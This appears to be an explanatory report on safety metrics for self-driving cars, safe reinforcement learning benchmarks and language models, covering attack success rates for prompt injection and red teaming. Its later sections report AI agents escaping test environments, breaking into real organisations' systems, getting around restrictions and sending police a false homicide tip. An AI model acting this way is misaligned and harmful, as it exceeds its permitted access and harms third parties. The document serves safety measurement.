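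In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate mileage for the whole US industry. They count 537 federal incident reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. From an industry association's totals, they estimate about 57 million miles for 2024. For 2025, they estimate Waymo's cumulative mileage from its announcements and scale it up using Waymo's assumed share of the industry, which gives about 187 million miles. On these estimates, the rate falls from 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025.

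The assumed share is the average of Waymo's approximate share of industry miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using a share of crashes to estimate a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as the rest of the industry, but crash rates are calculated to find out whether that is true. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68% alone. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, but the fall could be anything from 20% to 53%. Some of the fall probably comes from NHTSA's June 2025 amendment, which ended the reporting of some minor crashes halfway through the second year.

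Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium and argue that trends are more robust than absolute rates, because a bias that stays the same in both years cancels out. That is a good reason to prefer trends, but the bias does not stay the same if the reporting rule changes.

When a rate's denominator comes from a different source than its events, the two cover different driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* takes its events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports from many places, and its miles from California's test reports. From December 2020 to November 2024, 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles give a rate of 1.67 per million miles. The paper calls this comparable to the human rate of about 2.1, but warns that the places and the kinds of event don't match.

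Some of these errors raise the rate and others lower it. Counting incidents outside California and in commercial service raises it, because the test reports leave out those miles. Relying on the news lowers it, because most minor collisions are never reported there. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while California's mandatory collision reports reached 22 in a single month. The study's wider set of 75 incidents also includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance, which are not crashes. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so the closeness of 1.67 to 2.1 is not evidence that automated cars and people crash about equally often.

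The paper puts more weight on the trend in incidents per million miles, which fell slightly over the four years. It suggests that growing deployment, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents. The fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so chance could easily have produced it. The mismatch also changed during the period. As Waymo moved from testing to commercial service, more of its miles dropped out of the test reports, while any incidents in those miles could still enter the database.

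## Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

Researchers who train simulated robots can avoid many of the problems with crash rates. They can run the same robot past the same obstacles for the same number of steps, and the simulator records every unsafe step. This makes safety easier to compare than it is on the road, but algorithms still rank differently when researchers choose a different metric, safety limit or stage of training.

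### Reward, cost and the limit

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the action helped with the task. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training lasts for millions of steps, divided into episodes that each start afresh, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy throughout to earn more reward per episode.

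A robot that earns reward only for reaching a target may cut straight through an area it should avoid. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which the environment gives for unsafe steps and keeps separate from the reward. If C is the total cost of an episode, the usual problem is:

maximise the expected reward per episode, subject to E[C] ≤ d

Researchers choose the limit d, often 25. If every unsafe step counts as 1, a policy meets that limit when it averages no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy can therefore count as safe and still cause some harm, and individual episodes can exceed the limit because it applies only to the average.

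Many algorithms solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward:

score = reward − λ × (C − d)

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (C − d))

The second line raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below, and α sets how fast λ changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that this correction comes late, so the cost tends to overshoot and swing back. An algorithm can therefore finish training within the limit after exceeding it for much of the run.

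The formal limit and the published score can also be different quantities. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a new suite of simulated tasks, defines its limit on a discounted cost, which gives later steps less weight. With its discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step 200 steps into an episode counts 13% as much as one at the start. The published score is the undiscounted total, in which both count equally.

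### Two policies with the same average

Researchers score the same episodes in at least five ways. In the table, Cᵢ is the cost of episode i and N is the number of episodes.

| Metric | What it counts | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | all cost | ΣCᵢ ÷ N |
| Cost rate | all cost during training | total cost ÷ total training steps |
| Violation rate | episodes above the limit | (episodes with Cᵢ > d) ÷ N |
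| Size of violation | cost beyond the limit | Σ max(Cᵢ − d, 0) ÷ N |
| Longest unsafe run | consecutive unsafe steps | longest run ÷ steps in the episode |

Suppose the limit is 25 and each unsafe step costs 1. Policy A has a cost of 25 in every episode. Policy B has no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth.

| Metric | Policy A | Policy B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 25 | 25 | equal |
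| Cost per step, in 1,000-step episodes | 0.025 | 0.025 | equal |
| Episodes above the limit | 0% | 10% | A |
| Mean size of violation | 0 | 22.5 | A |
| Mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 25 | 250 | A |
| Episodes with any cost | 100% | 10% | B |

The longest unsafe run could favour either policy, depending on whether the unsafe steps come together or apart.

Which policy is safer depends on what the cost represents. If it is wear on a robot's joints, only the total matters and the policies are equally good. If long exposures do disproportionate damage, A is better. If any contact stops a production line for the day, B is much better, because it stops the line one day in ten instead of every day. A simulator that assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step doesn't specify which of these applies, much as a count of crashes doesn't show how severe they were.

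The violation rate is also very sensitive to small changes in cost near the limit. If A's cost rose from 25 to 26, its violation rate would jump from 0% to 100%, and B would replace A as the safer policy by this metric.

How researchers average the excess matters too. To measure violation during training, Tomilin and colleagues subtract the limit from the mean episode cost at each point, count negative results as zero, average the results, and divide by the limit. B scores zero because its mean cost never exceeds the limit of 25, even though every tenth episode exceeds it by 225.

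Policies like B exist in practice. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) tests CPO, an algorithm that tries to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update, on a task in which a robot steers between hazards to a series of goals. The finished policy had a mean cost of 42.6 per episode, and the worst half of its episodes had a mean of 85.2. Since the second figure is exactly double the first, the other half of the episodes must have had no cost.

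Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, propose a single metric, the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without exceeding any cost limit. They argue that it is more robust than mean cost because a few extreme episodes cannot distort it. The metric is useful for comparing how reliably algorithms learn a task, but as a measure of safety it treats an episode with a cost of 250 the same as one with a cost of 26, and the extreme episodes may matter most. It also favors faster agents, because episodes end at the goal and a faster agent completes more of them in a fixed number of steps.

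The word "cost" does not always refer to safety. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), the cost is the task objective, such as distance from a target, and safety is a separate condition that must hold at every moment. A single unsafe step counts as a failure, so A would fail in every episode and B in one out of ten.

### Algorithms that change places

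Eckel and colleagues argue that a long stay in a forbidden area is worse than several short visits with the same total cost. Their metric, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, has three steps:

1. For each episode, divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates.
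3. Average the highest tenth of the batch values, separately for each third of training.

The table compares pairs of algorithms from their results. TRPO-Lag, SAC-Lag and CPO also appear in other benchmarks. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to standard algorithms, and SAC-LB replaces the multiplier with a penalty that grows steeply near the limit. Lower values are safer in every column.

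| Task | Algorithm | Cost per training step | Mean episode cost after training | Longest unsafe run, last third of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D-2 | TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 9.0 | 0.18 |
| Circle2D-2 | SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0 | 0.57 |
| PointCircle1 | TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 74.7 | 0.58 |
| PointCircle1 | SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 182.4 | 0.21 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 0.05 | 27.1 | 0.39 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 0.01 | 42.6 | 0.19 |

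In each pair, the ranking depends on which column is used. The first pair also shows that the longest run can be misleading on its own. TRPO-Lag's agent learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone by the shortest route, which took nine of the episode's 50 steps, or 0.18, and broke the limit of 5 every time. SAC-LB's finished policy had no cost, but its agent was still making long visits to the zone late in training. Eckel and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend reading their metric together with the cost per episode.

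In the second pair, batch size may explain part of the reversal. TRPO-Lag collected 20 episodes at a time on that task and SAC-Lag collected one. The worst of 20 episodes is usually worse than a single episode, so the second step of the calculation raises TRPO-Lag's value even if both agents behave identically. In the batches that remain after the third step, the worst episode is among roughly the worst 0.5% of episodes for TRPO-Lag and the worst 10% for SAC-Lag. The third pair is free of this bias because both algorithms used batches of ten.

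Zhang and colleagues found a similar disagreement without changing the unit. They trained a simulated swimming robot with two algorithms that control the multiplier in the same way but update the policy differently. TRPOPID's finished policy had a lower average cost than CPPOPID's (21.3 against 22.4) but broke the limit more often (38% of the time against 28%). A buyer's choice between them would therefore depend on which measure the buyer cared about.

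Algorithms can also rank differently by how often they break a safety limit than by how far they exceed it. In training on a task in which a car pushes a box, two new algorithms, CPPOADRC and DDPGADRC, broke the limit 42% and 47% of the time, respectively. But the average size of CPPOADRC's violations was 11.7, compared with 2.9 for DDPGADRC. The difference in frequency is small next to the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for CPPOADRC). The fourfold difference in size is more convincing.

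### How the suites differ

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with three robots and three tasks, and proposed the cost rate as a measure of safety during training. Later suites built on it. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added robots, tasks and constraints, and *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added drones, robot arms and moving hazards. CRAX takes several tasks from Safety-Gymnasium but runs them on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster.

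| Suite | Examples of what adds cost | Limit | How the authors scale cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | entering a hazard, touching a vase, moving too fast | 25 | divide by the limit |
| GUARD | entering a hazard, touching a "ghost" that pursues the robot | 0 | divide by the cost of an algorithm that ignores safety |
| CRAX | entering a hazard, standing too tall, putting down the wrong foot | 25 | report it directly |

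With GUARD's limit of zero, the violation rate is the share of episodes with any cost. Policy A would then exceed the limit in every episode and policy B in one out of ten, which reverses their ranking at a limit of 25.

The same limit can be stricter on one task than on another. CRAX sets a limit of 25 per episode on every task, but an episode lasts 200 steps for a robot arm that reaches for a target and 2,000 for a humanoid that must not run too fast. The limit per step is ten times as high for the arm. In simulated time, the arm's episode lasts 4 seconds and the humanoid's 30, so the limit per second is 7.5 times as high. Comparing the two tasks requires choosing a measure of exposure, such as steps or simulated time, as comparing fleets of self-driving cars does.

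The cost of an unsafe step varies too. For the arm, touching a hazard incurs a fixed cost. In CRAX's navigation tasks, the cost of being inside a round hazard rises from zero at the edge to its maximum at the centre. If the maximum is 1, a total of 25 could mean 25 steps at the centre or 250 steps near the edge.

On some tasks, even an algorithm that ignores cost stays within the limit of 25. One ordinary algorithm of this kind averaged 15 on the easiest version of CRAX's walking task and 20 on the easiest version of its low-ceiling task, so it counted as safe on both. On the humanoid speed task, the same algorithm averaged 1,153.

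Scaling divides all the algorithms' costs on a task by the same number, so it preserves their order on that task but can change their order in an average over several tasks. Two of Ji and colleagues' tasks with a four-legged robot illustrate this. The last three columns show the published costs divided by the cost of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety. GUARD scales costs the same way, using a similar algorithm.

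| Algorithm | Circle task ÷ limit | Goal task ÷ limit | Average | Circle task ÷ PPO | Goal task ÷ PPO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 2.56 | 0.94 | 1.75 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| CUP | 0.82 | 1.33 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Averaged over the two tasks, CUP is safer when each algorithm's cost is divided by the permitted limit, but PPO-Lag is safer when it is divided by PPO's cost. PPO's cost on the circle task was almost 17 times the limit, so dividing by it makes PPO-Lag's serious violation there look minor. These two tasks were chosen because they show this effect, and the ranking might not reverse in an average over the whole suite.

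Dividing a safe algorithm's cost by that of an unsafe baseline can also hide a rise in danger. Zhao, Sun and colleagues replaced GUARD's stationary hazards with ghosts and found that the cost of the baseline, an algorithm that ignores safety, rose significantly for every robot. They also found that most of the safe algorithms appeared safer by this ratio. In an invented example, if a safe algorithm's cost rises from 10 to 15 while the baseline's rises from 20 to 40, its score improves from 0.50 to 0.38 although the robot causes 50% more harm.

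### Harm during training and harm after it

Harm during training matters when a robot learns in the real world, as Ji and colleagues expect more agents to do. A robot that learns in simulation can knock over virtual vases without breaking anything, so only its finished policy is dangerous. If the simulation is realistic, the mean cost after training is the right figure for that robot. Evaluating a robot that learns on a factory floor also requires the total cost over training.

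PointGoal1, the task on which CPO's cost fell in only half of its episodes, shows how cost during training can be weighed against the cost of the finished policy. Eckel and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps, over which, at the rates they published, CPO accumulated a total cost of about 100,000 and TRPO-Lag about 500,000. But CPO's finished policy had a cost 15.5 higher per episode than TRPO-Lag's. If both agents had learned in the real world, TRPO-Lag would have needed about 26,000 episodes of use to make up for its more dangerous training.

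That break-even point is only approximate, because Eckel and colleagues rounded the training rates to two decimal places and measured the finished policies over ten episodes in each of three training runs. CPO's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 0.01 per step is a cost of about 10 per episode during training, far below the 42.6 measured afterwards. Neither agent learned the task. Both ended with slightly negative rewards, while SAC-Lag reached a reward of about 26 at a cost of 57. An agent that barely attempts its task can look safe, just as a test car can have a better safety record if it is driven only on easy roads.

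CRAX provides a clearer example. Among policies that stayed within the limit, those trained with P3O, an algorithm that penalises violations more heavily the longer they continue, had the highest reward on eight of 24 task versions, more than for any other algorithm. But during training on the easiest versions, P3O had the largest violations of the four algorithms Tomilin and colleagues compared on all but one of the tasks where violations occurred. On the humanoid speed task, its average excess during training was larger than the limit, yet its finished policy had a cost of 19.3. A table of final scores would make P3O look safe because it would omit the violations during its hundreds of millions of training steps.

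Even the cost per episode can mislead during training if an episode ends when the robot falls. Suppose one hopping robot is unsafe on half its steps but falls after 40, and another is unsafe on only 3% of its steps and stays up for 1,000. If the limit is 25, the first robot meets it with a cost of 20, while the second exceeds it with a cost of 30. Eckel and colleagues saw this early in training on a hopping task, where TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB partly because its episodes were much shorter.

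### How far a shared cost function goes

The papers introducing these suites argue that a common platform makes algorithms comparable. Zhao, Sun and colleagues built every algorithm in GUARD on the same base algorithm, with the same network size and training procedure, so that differences in the results should come from how each one handles safety. This removes the problems that make crash rates so hard to compare. Two algorithms tested on one task with one metric are matched in a way that no car fleets have been in published comparisons.

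It is still a comparison of programs, and two programs with the same name can behave very differently. Ji and colleagues ran several published implementations of the same algorithms. On the humanoid speed task, TRPO-Lag's cost was 2.38 times the limit in their own version, 0.79 in another and 0.01 in a third. In their version CPO was much the safer of the two algorithms, at 0.01, but in the third it had the higher cost, at 0.19. (In that third version, both robots earned only about 5% of the reward that an unconstrained one did, so they had probably not learned to run.)

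Tuning can also change how algorithms rank. Tomilin and colleagues lowered a general setting that restricts how much a policy can change in one update. On a block-pushing task, this raised the reward of PPOLag, their version of PPO-Lag, from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under the limit. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the setting, had earned 50, so the change reversed the order of the two algorithms. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their results, since they tuned their new algorithm for the task but ran most of its competitors with default settings.

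The cutoff for "safe" matters too. Tomilin and colleagues count a finished policy as safe if its mean cost is below 25. The second column below shows their results recalculated with a 5% allowance, so that any mean cost up to 26.25 passes.

| Algorithm | Safe below 25 | Safe up to 26.25 |
|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 96% | 100% |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 92% |
| PPOPID | 79% | 96% |
| P3O | 71% | 79% |
| CRPO | 58% | 83% |

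Changing the cutoff moves PPOPID above FOCOPS and CRPO above P3O. An allowance of 5% is small, because chance can easily move a score that far. Each training run starts from different random numbers, and with ten runs per algorithm, the 95% confidence interval on a final score extended about 5% either way on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. With three runs, as Eckel and colleagues used, the average was about 40%. Some rankings are more stable, since PPOLag leads the others under both cutoffs.

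Scores from different suites may not be comparable even when their tasks derive from the same source. Tomilin and colleagues made CRAX's navigation tasks harder than the originals and warn that the scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results. They matched one task closely, in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, and trained the same type of algorithm on it in both suites. Both robots finished with a reward of nearly 3,000 and a cost close to 25. The robot in CRAX exceeded the limit by less during training, so the suites gave similar results for the safety of the finished policy but not for the harm done in training it.

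## Attack success rates and incident counts for language models

Language models have no crashes to count. Researchers test them by red teaming, or trying to make a model do something its developer forbids, and publish the share of attacks that worked. This attack success rate resembles a crash rate measured per attempt instead of per mile. But the testers decide how many attempts to make, so they can raise the rate by trying more often.

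### Four choices behind one percentage

An attack success rate depends on four things:

1. The harmful goals, usually written as requests that a model ought to refuse.
2. The number of attempts the testers allow for each goal.
3. The rule for combining attempts. Testers may count every attempt, or count a goal as reached if any attempt at it succeeds.
4. The judge that decides whether a response was harmful. It may be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model.

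If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. From the same model responses, a tester would publish 1% if they counted the share of attempts that succeeded, or 63% if they counted the share of goals achieved within 100 attempts. The lower figure describes the risk from an attacker who loses access after one failure, and the higher figure describes the risk from one who can keep trying.

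Attempts at the same goal are rarely independent. In an invented example, two models each fail on 1% of single attempts across 100 goals. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal, while the second always fails on one goal and never on the other 99. After 100 attempts per goal, the first model has failed at least once on about 63 goals and the second on only one. An attacker who learns from failed attempts creates the opposite problem, because later attempts succeed more often than the first.

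Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show how inaccurate the formula can be. The tests measured prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads while working. VentureBeat reports that on a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and come very close to 100% by the 200th. Attacks probably succeeded early in some test scenarios and never in others.

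### Conditions for comparing two rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid. It sets two conditions for a valid comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix that.

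One study reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. It used one response per goal for the rival and 392 for its own attack, and counted a goal as a success if the most promising of the 392 succeeded. With that many tries, an attack with a 0.56% chance of success per try on every goal would also score about 89%.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the new attack's experiment, drawing 49 responses per goal under each of 49 system settings. Under most settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded, compared with 31% for the rival attack. The ranking might therefore reverse if each attack had only one attempt, although the two figures come from separate experiments. The share of goals reached at least once in 49 attempts varied much more between settings than the single-attempt rate did. Some settings made success less likely on many goals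 but slightly more likely on others where it had been almost impossible. The average success rate barely changed, but over repeated attempts even the small chances led to successes.

Another study gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per goal, but its baseline sent the unaltered request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, on another Llama 2 model, and it succeeded on 83% of the 160 goals. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, give or take four points, and most of the others below 60%. These results suggest that extra attempts produced much of the methods' apparent advantage, but they don't prove that simple repetition matches the best method, because the judges were not identical.

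Many of the requests in that study were also harmless, which partly explains why unaltered requests succeeded on the first attempt 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. One asked about the subscription model of adult websites. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study would count answers to the two acceptable requests as successful attacks, even though answering them is not unsafe.

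Errors by the judge can make equally safe models look different. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of harmful responses caught × a) + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged × (1 − a))

In the researchers' example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model.

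Rare failures make the problem worse, even if the judge has the same error rates on both models. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. A model that gives harmful responses 1% of the time would score 5.9%, and one that gives them 0.1% of the time would score 5.1%, because most of the flagged responses would be false alarms.

Changing the judge has reversed a published ranking. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet according to a judge based on ChatGPT.

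Most of these examples use models that developers have since replaced, but the arithmetic applies to any model. The two conditions are also stricter than some conclusions require. Suppose the goals are the same and the judge is accurate. If an attack succeeds more often in a single attempt on one model than in 100 attempts on another, the first model is more vulnerable to that attack. The conclusion holds despite the unequal number of attempts, because more attempts on the first model could not lower the attack's success rate.

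### How much a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts these criticisms but denies that they make safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Kaur starts from the zero-event calculation used for fatal crashes. If a model gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. With 2,100 prompts, the upper limit is 0.14%.

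A clean result should change beliefs only if a less safe model would probably have failed. Kaur therefore compares a model that fails at rate p with one that fails half as often. The ratio of their chances of a clean result over n prompts is

Λ = ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))ⁿ

For 520 prompts and a p of 1%, Λ is 0.073, so a clean result shifts the odds about 14-fold towards the safer model. For a p of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the odds hardly move. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as failures become rarer:

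| Failure rate p | Prompts for a model at this rate to pass less than 5% of the time | Prompts for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit for a test. If failures are rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, a test of that size with no failures could not even double the odds, and a developer would need other evidence of safety. Kaur acknowledges that nobody has established whether the most catastrophic kinds of misuse fall below that rate.

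Kaur finds that, for a failure rate p of 1%, no failures in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence for the safer model as one failure does. One failure is still evidence for the safer model because a model with a 1% failure rate would average about five.

A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. Suppose a team of testers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the team fails once, the odds shift ninefold towards safety. If the team would instead succeed 85% of the time against a safe model, the same failure shifts the odds only 1.5-fold. The attack success rate against the unsafe model is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't show how strongly a failure supports the conclusion that a model is safe. Kaur also warns against counting a skilled tester's 100 linked probes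 as 100 trials rather than one, because each probe depends on the one before.

Kaur's audit covers eight published test suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough to show that a model's failures are uncommon, since a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt. None is large enough to reliably distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.5% of the time. The chance of detecting that difference ranges from 15% to 59% across the suites, and raising it to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

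The audit assumes failure rates instead of measuring them, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The percentages describe only what suites of these sizes could detect. They are also optimistic, because testers often write many prompts from one template. If each template has 25 variants and the correlation between their results is 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

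Published results often lack the numbers for such calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. Even when the counts are exact, it can be unclear what was counted. The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. If a single harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

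### System cards

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards give unusually detailed figures for prompt injection. The Opus 4.6 figures below come from VentureBeat, and the others come from a summary of the card for a later model, Claude Fable 5, by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
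|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

A reader could cite either 0% or 78.6% as the attack success rate for Opus 4.6. In the coding results, the rate was higher for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.6, but a stronger attack in the later test could explain the rise. The two system cards therefore don't establish that Anthropic's models became more vulnerable.

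Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 appear in the same comparison, which makes the ranking between them more credible. The size of the gap depends on what the percentages count, which Digital Applied doesn't specify. If they are rates per attempt and attempts are independent, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in 98% of scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 56% for Fable 5. If they are the shares of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, both models are far more resistant than those figures imply.

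Anthropic's summaries of resistance to misuse are even harder to quantify, because they often describe changes in words. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. It described Opus 5's behaviour over longer conversations as "in line with" that of Opus 4.8. These phrases show how one model compares with another in Anthropic's own tests, but readers can't compare them with another company's percentages.

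A second developer would choose its own goals, attackers, attempt limits and judge for its card, so even two prompt-injection rates of 1% would not show equal resistance. Testing the models on the same outside benchmark removes much of this difficulty. Anthropic says Mythos 5 achieved the lowest result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. If Gray Swan used the same attacks and attempt limits for every model, that result is better evidence of Mythos 5's rank than any figure in the table, though only for the kinds of attack in the benchmark.

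### Counting incidents

Developers also disclose harmful actions that nobody asked their models to take. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One incident comprised four runs against the same company, so the three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed.

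The first scan had missed some transcripts, and in September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which raised the number of runs involved from six to seven. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, an apparent rate almost 3,000 times lower than the first scan's. The rate fell because the wider search included training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and logs of subsidiary agents, most of which probably gave a model little opportunity to break into anything. The original 141,006 runs are therefore a better measure of exposure.

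One of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5, had a much higher rate in another test, a hacking exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent). In a simulation that Anthropic built to recreate its own incidents, the same model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both the 21% and the 80% come from exercises that gave the model an opportunity to do harm, so neither is the rate for ordinary use.

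Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts less severe cases into four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In one case the form belonged to the Philadelphia police, who received a false homicide tip, as CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The disclosure gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, as Rijo points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). Readers could easily mistake the "4" in Rijo's headline for a count of incidents, but it refers to the categories, each of which could contain many cases.

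Other disclosures give a rate but no count. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single outputs by the model). An agent may produce many completions during one task. If each task took 1,000 completions, the true rate were 0.01%, and completions were independent, nearly 10% of tasks would include such an attempt. Outsiders cannot calculate the number of attempts without knowing the total number of completions.

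### Counts without denominators

The best argument for publishing a count without a rate is that one confirmed case can be enough to act on. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic didn't need to know how often this happened to begin searching its own transcripts two days later, and it found its first three incidents the day after that. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from their criticisms when its purpose is to find examples of bad behaviour rather than to measure a rate.

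Waiting for a good denominator can also delay a warning, and a poor denominator can be worse than none. A company could add millions of harmless transcripts to its search and publish a reassuringly small rate, even if its models' behaviour hadn't changed. Anthropic also says it limited detail in October to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected organisations' systems. That justifies leaving out names and techniques, but not the number of transcripts reviewed, which would not identify anyone.

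Bare incident counts are hard to compare because they grow both with use and with the effort a company puts into searching. Anthropic would have looked safer if it had stopped after its first scan. A count also can't show whether a newer model misbehaves less often, because people may be using it more.

Exposure figures are sometimes easy to provide. In another disclosure, about contractors who used its models with some safety filters switched off, Anthropic reported around 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The October cases were reason enough for Anthropic to cut live internet access from its internal tests, but they don't justify ranking it below a developer that disclosed nothing, which may have had fewer such cases or may not have looked for them.

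## What would have to be reported

Anthropic decided for itself what to disclose about its models' break-ins. Companies that operate automated cars in the United States have less choice about which crashes to report, but NHTSA's Standing General Order doesn't require them to report their mileage. In 2026 NHTSA had to renew its authority to collect the reports, which gave critics a chance to ask the agency to collect mileage too.

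### The federal dispute over mileage

NHTSA refused to add fleet mileage to the reports required by its crash-reporting order. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, describes the order as a way to find safety defects early, not to produce comparison scorecards. The agency argues that adding mileage would change the focus of the reports and the burden on companies. If a company's crashes look suspicious, NHTSA can ask for its mileage during an investigation.

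Some defects need investigating whatever the rate of incidents per mile. In October 2023, for example, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

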